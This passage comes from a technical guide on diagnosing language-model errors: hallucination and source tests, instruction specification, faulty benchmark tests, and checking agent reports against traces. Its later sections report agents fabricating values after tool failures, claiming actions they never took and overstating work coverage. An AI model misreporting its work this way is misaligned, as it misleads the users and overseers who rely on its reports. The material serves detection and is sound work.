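| No policy text and nothing learned | 30 days (4), 14 days (3), 28 days (2), no returns (1) | 1.28 | 3 |
| This year's page | 14 days (10) | 0 | 10 |
| Last year's page | 30 days (10) | 0 | 0 |
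| No page, but last year's policy learned in training | 30 days (9), 14 days (1) | 0.33 | 1 |

The test catches the arbitrary invention because no figure is much more likely than the others. It misses both stale answers because the model has a consistent source for them, and it could also miss an invention if the model settled on a common figure such as 30 days.

The method's developers call the errors it detects confabulations, and *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes these as only a subset of hallucinations. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" differently, for errors that no rewording corrects.

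A model can be uncertain about a fact it has, so high entropy doesn't show that it lacks the fact either. *HACK* therefore measures certainty separately from knowledge. Of the errors that models made despite having the knowledge, 9% to 43% were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. With semantic entropy as the measure, the figure for an instruction-tuned Mistral model was 31% on one set of questions, and an engineer who relied on entropy alone would have accepted those errors as reliable answers.

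A single entropy score for a longer answer could hide one invented detail. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) instead takes one claim at a time and groups 25 new answers by whether they support it, contradict it or do neither.

### Signals inside the model

An engineer with access to the model's internal state can examine it as the model answers, looking for signs that the answer came from the supplied text or from memory. Passage attribution, described earlier, instead estimates the influence of individual passages by removing them.

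One signal is attention, the weight the model gives to each earlier token (a word or part of a word) as it generates the next one. *LEMON* (2026) describes a 2024 method called Lookback Lens, which compares the average weight on the prompt, $\bar A_p$, with the average weight on the answer so far, $\bar A_r$:

$$\rho=\frac{\bar A_p}{\bar A_p+\bar A_r}.$$

If prompt tokens receive an average weight of 0.001 and answer tokens 0.004, the ratio is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.004) = 0.2. A low ratio means the model is mostly continuing its own words, which makes unsupported content more likely. But a well-supported answer can also have a low ratio. For example, after writing "14" from the sale page, the model hardly needs the page to write "days". In *CORTEX*, Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) address this by also counting information that reached a word through earlier words. They report substantially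 better detection on two benchmarks with three models.

In *TPA*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) divide the probability of each token among seven sources, including the question, the retrieved text and earlier tokens. They report better detection than earlier methods on five open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. *LUMINA* (2025) rates an answer as more likely to be a hallucination if the model relied much more on internal knowledge than on the documents. This assumes the documents are right. If the model ignored last year's sale page and correctly answered 14 days from memory, *LUMINA* would rate that answer as more likely to be a hallucination.

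A more direct way to identify the source is to use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers it computes while processing text). Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes on examples where only one source was available. They removed a name from a Wikipedia passage if the model could recall the name without the passage, and left it in otherwise.

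On three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the probes distinguished memory from context with an F1 score of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. A classifier that saw only the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so some of the answers, but not most, could be guessed from the wording. On two other question sets, the probes were 92% to nearly 100% accurate without retraining, but each set called for only one of the two labels, which makes the task easier. F1 was 0.77 to 0.81 when passages contradicted what a model had learned, and 0.72 when the correct answer appeared in an unrelated passage. Each model needs its own probe, which often has to be retrained when the model is.

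A probe that correctly identifies memory as the source of an answer doesn't show whether that memory is true, false or out of date. If the only labels are "memory" and "context", there is also no label for an answer the model made up.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) examined which errors look different from correct recall. They gave two open models 12,293 factual prompts, then blocked the flow of information from each prompt's subject and measured how much the prediction changed. A large change meant the error came from an association with the subject, as when a model might say Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together. A smaller change meant the error had little to do with the subject.

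The table gives results for Llama-3-8B as AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing would score 0.5.

| What the detector reads | Errors weakly linked to the subject | Errors from an association |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state for the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state for the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
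| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that these signals mainly show whether the model recalled something, not whether it was true. The attention result is partly circular because they used attention to sort the errors, but the hidden states show the same pattern. Sampling tests also detected the associated errors poorly. Recall of outdated facts would probably also resemble correct recall, although the study did not test such facts.

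In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the kinds of statement they were trained on, but failed to detect false statements made in order to agree with a user. Training the probes on every kind of statement together restored high scores, so a probe may do well only on types of error its developers anticipated.

Other research looks for circuits, which are connected parts of a model that perform a particular function. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 account in which a model declines to answer by default, and recognising a familiar name switches that default off. A model might then recognise a celebrity's name, fail to recall the person's birthplace, and answer anyway. The 2026 study searched 32,768 features in a small model's internal state and found one that helped to start a refusal,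 but none that marked wrong answers. The features most associated with wrong answers concerned topic, phrasing and format. These findings help explain why a model might answer when it should decline, but they don't yet give engineers a way to detect false answers.

### Asking the model where its answer came from

An engineer could ask the model whether it used the document or its own knowledge. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied how four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters produce such self-reports. They used simple facts, such as capitals and authors, and one-sentence documents.

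Replacing or removing the document after the model had answered never changed its report. Replacing the stored internal state for the question and answer with the state from another run, while keeping the words the same, did change it. In every eligible case, the model then named the source it had named in that other run. The reports therefore depend on information stored while answering, not on rereading the document.

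This doesn't establish that the reports are accurate. Afendulev and colleagues used only runs in which the original answer and report were as expected, and the stored information may record that a supporting document was available rather than that the model used it. An engineer trying this should ask in the original conversation, because pasting the answer into a new one without the document would lose the stored information.

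### What access each test needs

Companies that use a closed model through an online service usually see only its text, which rules out reading its attention or hidden states.

| Test | Access to the model | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions and altered prompts | Text only | The correct answer |
| Completing the original article | Text only, with reasoning turned off | The correct answer and the article; about $500 to test one leading model on all 2,150 facts |
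| Semantic entropy | Text only, with randomness turned on | A second model to compare meanings |
| Attention ratio | Attention weights | Labelled examples to choose a threshold |
| Probe for memory or context | Hidden states | Training examples made for that model |
| Search for internal features | Hidden states | A tool trained to break those states into features |
| Asking for the source | Text only | The original conversation |

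For a closed model, a company can instead have a second, open model read the documents and the answer, and apply a probe to the second model. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tested this approach with four open models. Probes trained on one dataset had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering in another, but only 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. Even an accurate score would only indicate whether the documents support the answer. The second model did not write the answer, so its internal state can't show whether the closed model used the documents or its memory.

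## Tests that vary the instructions

In history (d), the shop's assistant had the right page and still answered 30 days, because the shop had told it to state the standard return window. Better documents wouldn't change that answer, and the assistant would probably give it every time it was asked. To find this fault, the engineer has to change the instruction.

### Changing one instruction and asking again

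In the basic experiment, the engineer adds the requirement missing from the prompt, or removes the misleading one, and keeps the model, the documents and the customer's question the same. The engineer then runs the question several times with each version of the prompt. The shop would replace "state the standard return window" with "state the return window that applies to the item".

The meaning of the result depends on the instructions in the original prompt. The table applies when the model's context includes the current sale page and the fact that the jacket came from the sale.

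| Original prompt asked for | Answer after the engineer corrects or repeats the requirement | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| The standard window | 14 days | Specification failure, as in (d) |
| The standard window | 30 days | Specification failure plus a second fault, since the model also ignored the new instruction or misread the page |
| The window for the item | 14 days | Instruction-following error that repetition happens to correct |
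| The window for the item | 30 days | Instruction-following error, or the model misread the page |

The new instruction must not contain the answer. An instruction such as "sale goods have a 14-day window" would probably also correct histories (a) and (b), so a missing document would look like a bad instruction. The engineer should also compare the tool calls, because a request for "the window that applies to the item" might prompt the assistant to run the order lookup that it skipped in (e).

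*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a clear instruction-following error. Given a programming task with 20 requirements, the model built nearly the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong part of the program. It passed 121 of 137 tests and failed the 16 that checked for the functions in their specified location. No requirement was missing from the specification. After further training, the model passed all 137 tests.

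*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* classifies instruction-following errors by where the model's written reasoning first goes wrong. The model may overlook an instruction, prioritize the wrong one when two conflict, or reach the right decision and then write something else. A shorter prompt might help with overlooked instructions, and a stated order of priority might help with conflicts. The method works only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

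A correct answer doesn't prove that the model followed the instruction, since the model might have given the same answer without it. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) tests whether small models follow instructions by keeping the task fixed and changing only the instruction line, for example by asking for an incorrect answer to a multiple-choice question. A model that still picks the right option can do the task but isn't following the instruction.

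If rerunning is too expensive, an engineer can compare the specification with the output by hand. *SpecFirst* (2026) did this for 50 failed software tests. In 10%, the specification omitted the behaviour being tested. The most common type of failure, at 52%, was that the system didn't carry out the specification. But reading alone can't show that adding the omitted behaviour to the specification would have changed the code.

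### Requirements that nobody stated

No prompt states everything, and models fill many of the gaps by themselves. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models do this. They compiled 60 requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of its task's 20 requirements, and the selection rotated so that every requirement was stated in some prompts and left out of others. Scripts and a judge model checked the outputs against the requirements.

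Leaving a requirement out lowered the share of outputs that met it by an average of 22.6 percentage points, but in 41.1% of cases the model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. It did so for 70.7% of requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of those that apply under certain conditions, such as warning travellers about the weather. The shop's missing rule applies only to sale goods, so it is the conditional kind, which models meet less reliably when it is unstated.

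A model's guesses about unstated requirements can also change when the model is updated. Across updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3, scores fell by more than 20 points on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One GPT-4o update in 2024 made the model 48% less likely to write skimmable text. An engineer may blame the new model because the same prompt worked the week before. Going back to the old model would restore the behaviour, but so would stating the requirement, which is more likely to keep working after the next update.

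Stating every requirement can also cause failures, because models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. Some requirements conflicted, but compliance with others fell without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o's compliance with "use analogies and examples" fell by 81.3 percentage points. Yang and colleagues attribute this to models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

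Adding a missing sentence can therefore cause an instruction-following error somewhere else. The rerun should include the question that failed and questions that worked before. Yang and colleagues also used a search procedure to choose which requirements to state. It raised average compliance by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by 41% to 45%, partly by dropping requirements that the model met without being told.

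Some instruction failures in recent models look worse than they are. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) includes a constraint that bans a particular letter. Of GPT-5.2's 493 recorded failures, 443 were replies that called the request infeasible and used the banned letter while explaining why. Of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 628 failures, 566 were real attempts that broke the rule. An engineer who saw only the failure counts might retrain GPT-5.2 when the request itself needed changing.

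### Writing the requirements down first

Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, tested what happens when people have to spell out their requirements before they prompt a model. Seventy-two participants used ChatGPT-4o to write a Python program that either suggested meeting times or checked whether resources could cover a set of requests. Everyone with the same program got the same short description, and the three groups of 24 differed only in what they had to write before starting.

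| Condition | What participants wrote first | Average failures on 33 hidden tests | Failure rate on tests of rules that must always hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | Nothing | 21.54 | 92.7% |
| Structured | Goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions | 19.67 | 85.4% |
| Constraint-complete | A longer template that also covered rules that must always hold, forbidden behaviour, edge cases and tie-breaks | 11.38 | 31.5% |

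The short template barely helped, while the long one cut failures by 47%. The condition accounted for 44% of the variation in failures:

$$\eta^2=\frac{\text{variation between the groups}}{\text{total variation}}=0.44.$$

The 44% figure describes differences between participants' scores, not the share of failures that vague specifications caused. Even with the long template, only one of the 24 submissions passed every test.

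The evidence is also less certain than the 44% figure makes it look. In a second analysis that adjusted for the task, the long template roughly halved the expected failures, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

The experiment changed the people as well as the prompts. Participants who wrote nothing first overestimated their code's score by about 23 percentage points, while those with the long template underestimated theirs by about 22. Thinking through the rules may have made the long-template group check the code more carefully. Researchers could isolate the effect on the model by giving it the finished specifications with no person involved.

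### When removing an instruction helps

More detail in a prompt doesn't always improve the answer. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, removed one constraint at a time from programming problems and compared ten models' answers with and without it. On HumanEval, a set of short problems, the share of problems solved fell by an average of 11.8 percentage points. On LiveCodeBench, whose longer problems repeat information in examples and format notes, it fell by only 0.9 points.

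The small change on LiveCodeBench was the net result of gains and losses. The average model failed about 39 problems it had previously solved and solved 29 it had previously failed. One of the newly solved problems asked for the shortest journey that visits every city on a road network. The original version gave a maximum road length, and the model's program wrongly subtracted the longest single road instead of the longest path. Without the maximum, the model wrote a correct program. Akli and colleagues think the maximum, together with a warning about large numbers, had prompted a memorised shortcut.

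Akli and colleagues found 14 LiveCodeBench problems on which removing a constraint improved the results of at least two models and worsened none, which they take as evidence that some constraints mislead models. Luck could explain much of this, because 27 problems in total improved in at least two models, and about 31 would have done so if each model's improvements had been spread randomly across problems. Akli and colleagues also tested prompts with added typing and formatting errors. These errors turned 296 failures into successes (calculated by subtraction from their totals), compared with 294 for removing a constraint.

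An engineer who deletes an instruction and gets a better answer should also try a harmless edit, such as swapping two unrelated lines. If the harmless edit corrects the answer about as often, the deleted instruction probably wasn't the cause.

### When every sample agrees on the wrong reading

Asking the same question repeatedly, as in the sampling tests described earlier, can miss a vague prompt. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that when a prompt allows several readings, coding models often settle on one wrong reading rather than giving answers that differ.

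Researchers asked three models for ten programs per problem and ran the programs on the same inputs. They were looking for failures in which all ten programs behaved identically and none was correct. For example, one problem was to find the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs always returned the largest number of any kind, but the tests required the largest whole number.

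With the original problem descriptions, this happened on over 10% of problems in MBPP, a set of beginner-level exercises, over 3% in HumanEval, and up to 32% in LiveCodeBench. Ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions raised the MBPP rate to between 23% and 55%. Making the descriptions deliberately vague barely changed the LiveCodeBench rate, which probably has more to do with difficulty than vagueness, because a model can fail a hard problem in the same way every time.

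Richter and Papadakis also simulated an assistant that asks a clarifying question only when its samples disagree. The assistant gave a wrong answer without asking on 11% to 50% of the underspecified problems, depending on the set.

Ten matching answers are weak evidence even that the model has only one reading. To have confidence $1-\delta$ that all other readings have a combined probability of at most $\varepsilon$, an engineer needs

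$$k=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}\right\rceil$$

matching answers. For 95% confidence and a probability of 1%, that is about 300. Ten matching answers only limit the other readings to about 26%.

If a prompt seems vague, it helps to list its possible readings, write a version of the prompt for each, and see which version reproduces the original answer.

### Following the words too closely

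Models that follow instructions more reliably can expose faults in old prompts. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it warned that prompts written for earlier models could produce unexpected results. Earlier models had interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts of them, while Opus 4.7 "takes the instructions literally". Anthropic advised users to revise their prompts but did not say how often the old ones caused problems.

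Suppose an earlier model ignored the shop's instruction about the standard window and answered correctly from the sale page. The shop then switches to a model that follows the instruction.

| Model | Original instruction | Corrected instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 14 days | 14 days |
| Newer model | 30 days | 14 days |

An engineer who runs only the original instruction will conclude that the newer model is worse. Running all four combinations of model and instruction shows that the original instruction was wrong, and that the mistake went unnoticed because the earlier model followed instructions poorly.

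Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, measured how much worse agents perform when an instruction is incomplete but the missing requirements can be found elsewhere. In their example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The payment records show that most of the timed-out orders had already gone through, so an agent that does only what the owner asked will charge those customers twice.

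One study tested eight leading models on 64 software and research tasks with five requirements each. The first instruction covered at most two requirements, and the model could discover the rest from the project's files or by running experiments. The models' completion rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with this partial instruction than with a full one. The tasks were designed to have large gaps, so these figures don't show how often incomplete instructions cause failures in ordinary work.

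The share of requirements that models met was 16 to 34 points higher when the system prompt described the user's instruction as evidence of what was needed than when it instructed them to treat the instruction as complete. Because the second prompt instructed the models to be literal, this comparison doesn't show how literal they are by default.

Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the models. In many failed runs, the agent fixed the reported case but missed the general rule, or never opened the record that mattered. Under the basic experiment, however, these count as specification failures, because the full instruction raised success. That classification is right, but the owner may not know enough to write the full instruction. Liu and colleagues also analysed 100 real coding conversations and found that 56% of first instructions left out something the work turned out to need.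 Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project, so improving the agent would also help.

Doing what the user asks can also lead a model to repeat a claim it knows is false. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, wrote 300 false premises and tested eight models on them. The models reliably corrected false claims presented alone, but when the same claims appeared inside a request for some other task, they failed to correct them 19% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. Four of the models failed more than 80% of the time.

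A customer might, for example, ask the shop's assistant to write an email saying that she has 30 days to return the jacket. If the assistant writes it, the engineer can ask separately whether 30 days is right. If the assistant then corrects the figure, that would show it had the information and that the form of the request affected whether it used it.

### True answers that break the task

A model can also correct an error when the task doesn't allow it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, give the example of a teacher who wants a summary of a student's essay that calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period. A summary that calls him Chinese would be true but would misrepresent what the student wrote.

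Researchers replaced names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts with wrong ones and asked models to summarise the altered texts. GPT-4o restored the original name in over 5% of cases, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did so about half as often. GPT-4o restored 11.8% of the names from the first quarter of a text but only 1.0% of those from the last quarter.

Adding an instruction to use only the given text roughly halved the rate at which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 corrected mistakes in it. The original prompt, "Summarize the given text", left open whether to preserve mistakes. The corrections that disappeared therefore look like specification failures, and those that remained look like instruction-following errors. Li and colleagues call all of these corrections hallucinations.

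The shop could have this problem if a customer disputed a refund from last year. An employee might ask the assistant to summarise last year's sale page, and the assistant might write 14 days, taking the figure from the current policy. Checking the summary against the current policy would not reveal the error. An instruction to use only the supplied page would help here, but it would make a stale page more harmful when customers ask about a new purchase.

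### Tests that demand what the task never stated

When a benchmark's tests include an unstated requirement, a correct solution can count as a model failure. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that developers have often used to compare coding models. The model sees a description of the problem and the existing code, but not the tests used to grade its solution.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4%:

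- In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of the solution. One problem asked for better diagrams of Python programs, but its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned. A working solution with any other function name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
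- The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems that were difficult for o3, which were the only ones audited. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10%.

Passing these tests can be misleading too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a parameter from the software's release notes that the description didn't mention. A model trained on the original solution can meet a hidden requirement that an equally capable model without that training will fail to meet.

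The same fault affects tests of instruction-following. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found a test whose prompt required the letter "o" at least six times but whose automatic checker required fewer than six, so any model that followed the prompt would fail.

To check a suspected case, an engineer can add the hidden requirement to the description and run the model again. If stating the name `get_annotation` makes the solution pass, the original description was at fault. The result is harder to interpret when the tests cover extra features, because adding those to the description makes the task larger and the model may fail for a new reason. The better repair for the function name is to make the test accept any working solution, since the person who reported the problem wanted better diagrams and had no reason to care what the function was called.

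## Comparing what an agent reports with what it did

In history (e), the assistant reported an order lookup that it never ran. The engineer can find this fault without rerunning anything, by comparing the assistant's report with the system's trace. Rewording the shop's instructions would not reveal it.

### Checking a report claim by claim

The engineer splits the final report into claims that a record could confirm or refute. For each claim, they look for the tool call behind it, the call's result and the state of the affected system afterwards, then mark the claim as supported, contradicted or unrecorded. Suppose the assistant tells the customer that it has checked her order, added a note to her account and cancelled the courier's pickup, and that a returns label is in her inbox.

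| Claim | Tool call | Result | End state | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It added a note | Add note | Success | The note is on the account | Supported |
| It cancelled the pickup | Cancel pickup | Error | The courier is still coming | Contradicted |
| It checked the order | None | None | Nothing to inspect | Contradicted |
| The label is in her inbox | Send email | Accepted for sending | Outside the shop's systems | Unrecorded |

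A trace with no lookup in it contradicts the assistant's claim to have made one only if the trace is complete. If the harness sometimes drops calls from the log, the lookup may have happened but not been logged.

The evidence also has to concern the same thing as the claim. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines reports that coding agents gave to real developers. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live system was "deployed and healthy". A health check had passed, but for an older version of the software. Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if the applicable records contradict it or if it goes beyond what those records establish, but not merely because a test is missing.

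### Four outcomes for a required step

Knowing that a required step went wrong doesn't settle what to repair. The shop's order lookup could turn out in four ways.

| What happened to the lookup | What the trace contains | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant never attempted it | No call | The harness, which should block the answer until the lookup has run |
| It failed and the assistant said so | A call, an error and an admission | The order tool |
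| It failed and the assistant reported success | A call, an error and a claim to have checked | The order tool and the assistant's reporting |
| It succeeded but did not meet the request | A call and a valid result for the customer's previous order | How the assistant selects the order |

An assistant can truthfully report that it ran a lookup even when the lookup returned the wrong order, so the engineer also has to compare the log with the request. One agent in Yang and colleagues' data merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". The user had wanted it to update a pull request linked to a contributor's copy of the project, but the agent had pushed to the main repository.

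*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 596 agent runs, mostly synthetic, that average 24 steps. Annotators judge an action separately from the agent's later report of it. Suppose an agent with read-only access tries to edit a document's title, receives a permission error, and tells the user that it has changed the title. The attempt is an error about what the system can do, and the report is an error about the state of the task. Granting the permission would make the edit work, but the agent might still report the next failed edit as a success.

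The annotators also distinguish false statements about the world from false statements about the run. If a tool returns a hotel price of $120 and the agent reports $90, that is a factual error. If the email tool fails and the agent says it sent the email, that is a state error.

One reply can contain both an invented fact and a false statement about what the agent did. In one HINTBench run, a lookup for a hotel's address timed out, but the agent replied that it had retrieved all the addresses and gave an invented one for that hotel. Wang and colleagues give each step only one primary label. They label this step as factual, which leaves out the false statement about the lookup. An engineer who splits the reply into claims would find both errors.

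Models are much better at recognising a risky run than at diagnosing it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average F1 of 80 for separating risky runs from safe ones, but only 36 for finding the risky steps and naming their exact type. Trained people scored 73 on the second task.

### When a tool returns nothing usable

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) tests what a model reports after a tool fails. Its 1,024 test items cover 16 fictional company systems, including banking, HR, stock, flights and medical results. Each item asks for a value that only the tool can supply, such as an account balance. The harness forces the model to call the tool, and every call returns the same unusable result, so retrying can't help.

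They ran gemini-2.5-flash under three prompts they wrote themselves. The neutral prompt gave no instruction about tool results, the deployment prompt instructed the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, and the strict prompt gave the same instruction more firmly. They counted a response as dishonest if it presented a value without a warning, or if it declined and gave a false reason, such as having no access to account balances.

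Across the 688 questions the tool was supposed to be able to answer, the dishonest rate was 10.2% with the neutral prompt, 14.1% with the deployment prompt and 12.1% with the strict one. The rate depended heavily on whether the tool returned an explicit error.

| What the tool returned | Neutral | Deployment | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Marked as an error** | | | |
| Server error | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
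| Timeout | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Marked "ok"** | | | |
| The word "REDACTED" in place of the value | 30.2% | 45.3% | 46.5% |
| Garbled text in place of the value | 16.3% | 23.3% | 20.9% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | 7.0% | 18.6% | 10.5% |
| A response without the needed field | 11.6% | 14.0% | 9.3% |
| No data | 5.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| A response cut off before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% | 4.7% |

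The 46.5% is an extreme case. Averaged over the six kinds of result marked "ok", the rate was 13% to 19%, depending on the prompt. The rate also includes responses that repeated the unusable text as if it were the answer. If the tool returns "#Zx!!", a response that gives the balance as "$4,182.30" and one that gives it as "#Zx!!" both count as fabrication. However, the model invented only the dollar figure, and a customer could see that something was wrong with the other balance.

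Sethi and colleagues also tested the standard prompts of three agent frameworks (software kits for building agents). The rates were 24.7% for CrewAI, 13.4% for LlamaIndex and 12.1% for smolagents. The first two came from a different procedure, so they aren't directly comparable with the rest. None of the nine frameworks they inspected included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails.

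Requiring the model to write whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering cut the dishonest rate under the deployment prompt from 14.1% to 0.9%. Telling it to verify the result, without naming a failure state, left the rate at 4.5% when the new instruction replaced the old one and 6.5% when it followed the old one. But every tool call in the benchmark fails, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would look perfect, and the test can't show whether the "OK" or "FAILED" instruction makes the model reject good results.

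### Dividing blame between the model and the harness

Sethi and colleagues conclude that the fabrication happens largely because the model has to infer a failure that is not stated explicitly in its input. If so, the harness is mostly at fault, and it could convert unusable results into explicit errors before the model receives them. That repair is sensible, but the conclusion understates the model's part in the failure. The model's input contained the word "REDACTED", and the model responded honestly to such results more than half the time. The prompt also contributed, since adding one instruction removed most of the dishonest answers without any change to the tool.

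Explicit errors don't always lead to honest reports, either. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents in 2,100 multi-step runs with faults in real files, databases and a local web server. The agents asserted wrong or unsupported answers in 15.3% of runs where the operating system denied access to a file, and in 38.3% of runs where a tool silently returned only part of the data. These agents could look for the data elsewhere, which probably gave them more ways to reach a wrong answer than Sethi and colleagues' single lookup did.

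Instructing agents never to fabricate cut the fabrication rate from 15% to 6% when the system denied access, but did not lower it when the data was incomplete (38% before, 40% after). An agent that hasn't detected the missing rows has no reason to apply the instruction.

Sometimes a tool returns a wrong result that contains nothing to alert the model. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi sent misnamed search filters to 15 public research services. Ten ignored at least one filter and returned the unfiltered count without warning, and this count was up to 691 times too large. An agent that repeats the count has reported the tool's result accurately, so anyone comparing its claim with the log would find the claim supported.

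Dip and colleagues expose such faults with extra queries. For example, if the shop's stock tool works properly,

$$N(\text{sale jackets})+N(\text{other jackets})=N(\text{all jackets}).$$

If it returns 400 for all three, it has ignored the filter. Dip and colleagues tested this kind of check on seven open models, using faults the check was designed to find. How the harness responded to a failed check made a large difference.

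| What the harness did | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Ran no check | 74.0% |
| Warned the model | 70.1% |
| Warned the model, with a prompt allowing "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Withheld the count | 1.7% |

Without a check, the model has no evidence of the fault, so the error comes from the tool and the harness. If the harness warns the model and the model still reports the count, the error is partly the model's. Results improved when the prompt allowed "cannot be determined", which suggests that the original prompt also contributed by implying that the answer had to be a number.

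The agents mostly replied that they couldn't determine the count, so the 1.7% doesn't mean they found the right one. Correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Warnings can also make models too cautious. A warning system lowered the accuracy of three GPT-5.6 models on tasks without faults from 92% to 72%.

### How often agents overstate their work

Agents also misreport their work when every tool functions. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five file-review tasks, such as a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. The files fitted within each model's input limit, and the researchers asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. They counted a file as covered if at least one line unique to it appeared in the tool results.

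Agents left at least one file uncovered in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In their reports on these runs, agents explicitly claimed full coverage 52.8% of the time, didn't mention the gap 27.5% of the time, and admitted it 19.6% of the time. The table shows each model's rates.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Of these, claimed full coverage | Of these, didn't mention the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64.0% | 18.7% |
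| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34.1% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 51.7% | 13.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58.3% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 62.7% | 22.4% |
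| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 73.7% | 8.8% |

An engineer who checked only explicit claims would think Grok-4.6 much more reliable than it is, because most of its incomplete reports did not mention the gap. To catch omissions, the engineer has to list the steps the request requires and look for each one in the trace.

Runs that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for runs that covered every file. These rates probably don't apply to ordinary work, because Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding after simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

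Yang and colleagues provide better evidence about ordinary work. They sampled 435 work reports from real coding sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.2% of them. To learn what kinds of claim go wrong, they separately classified 339 claims that the agent had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them.

| Kind of problem | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | Reporting that all changes were in place when part of the page still had the old controls |
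| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | Giving the number of pending tasks as 14 when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Presenting an untested theory about silent audio as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Crediting a new version with an old version's health check |

Some claims belong to more than one category. The 69.3% figure covers problems that users noticed, and a user is more likely to notice that a feature doesn't work than that a technical explanation is wrong. Many of the overstated claims came with real edits and passing tests, so evidence that the agent did some work doesn't show that its report is accurate.

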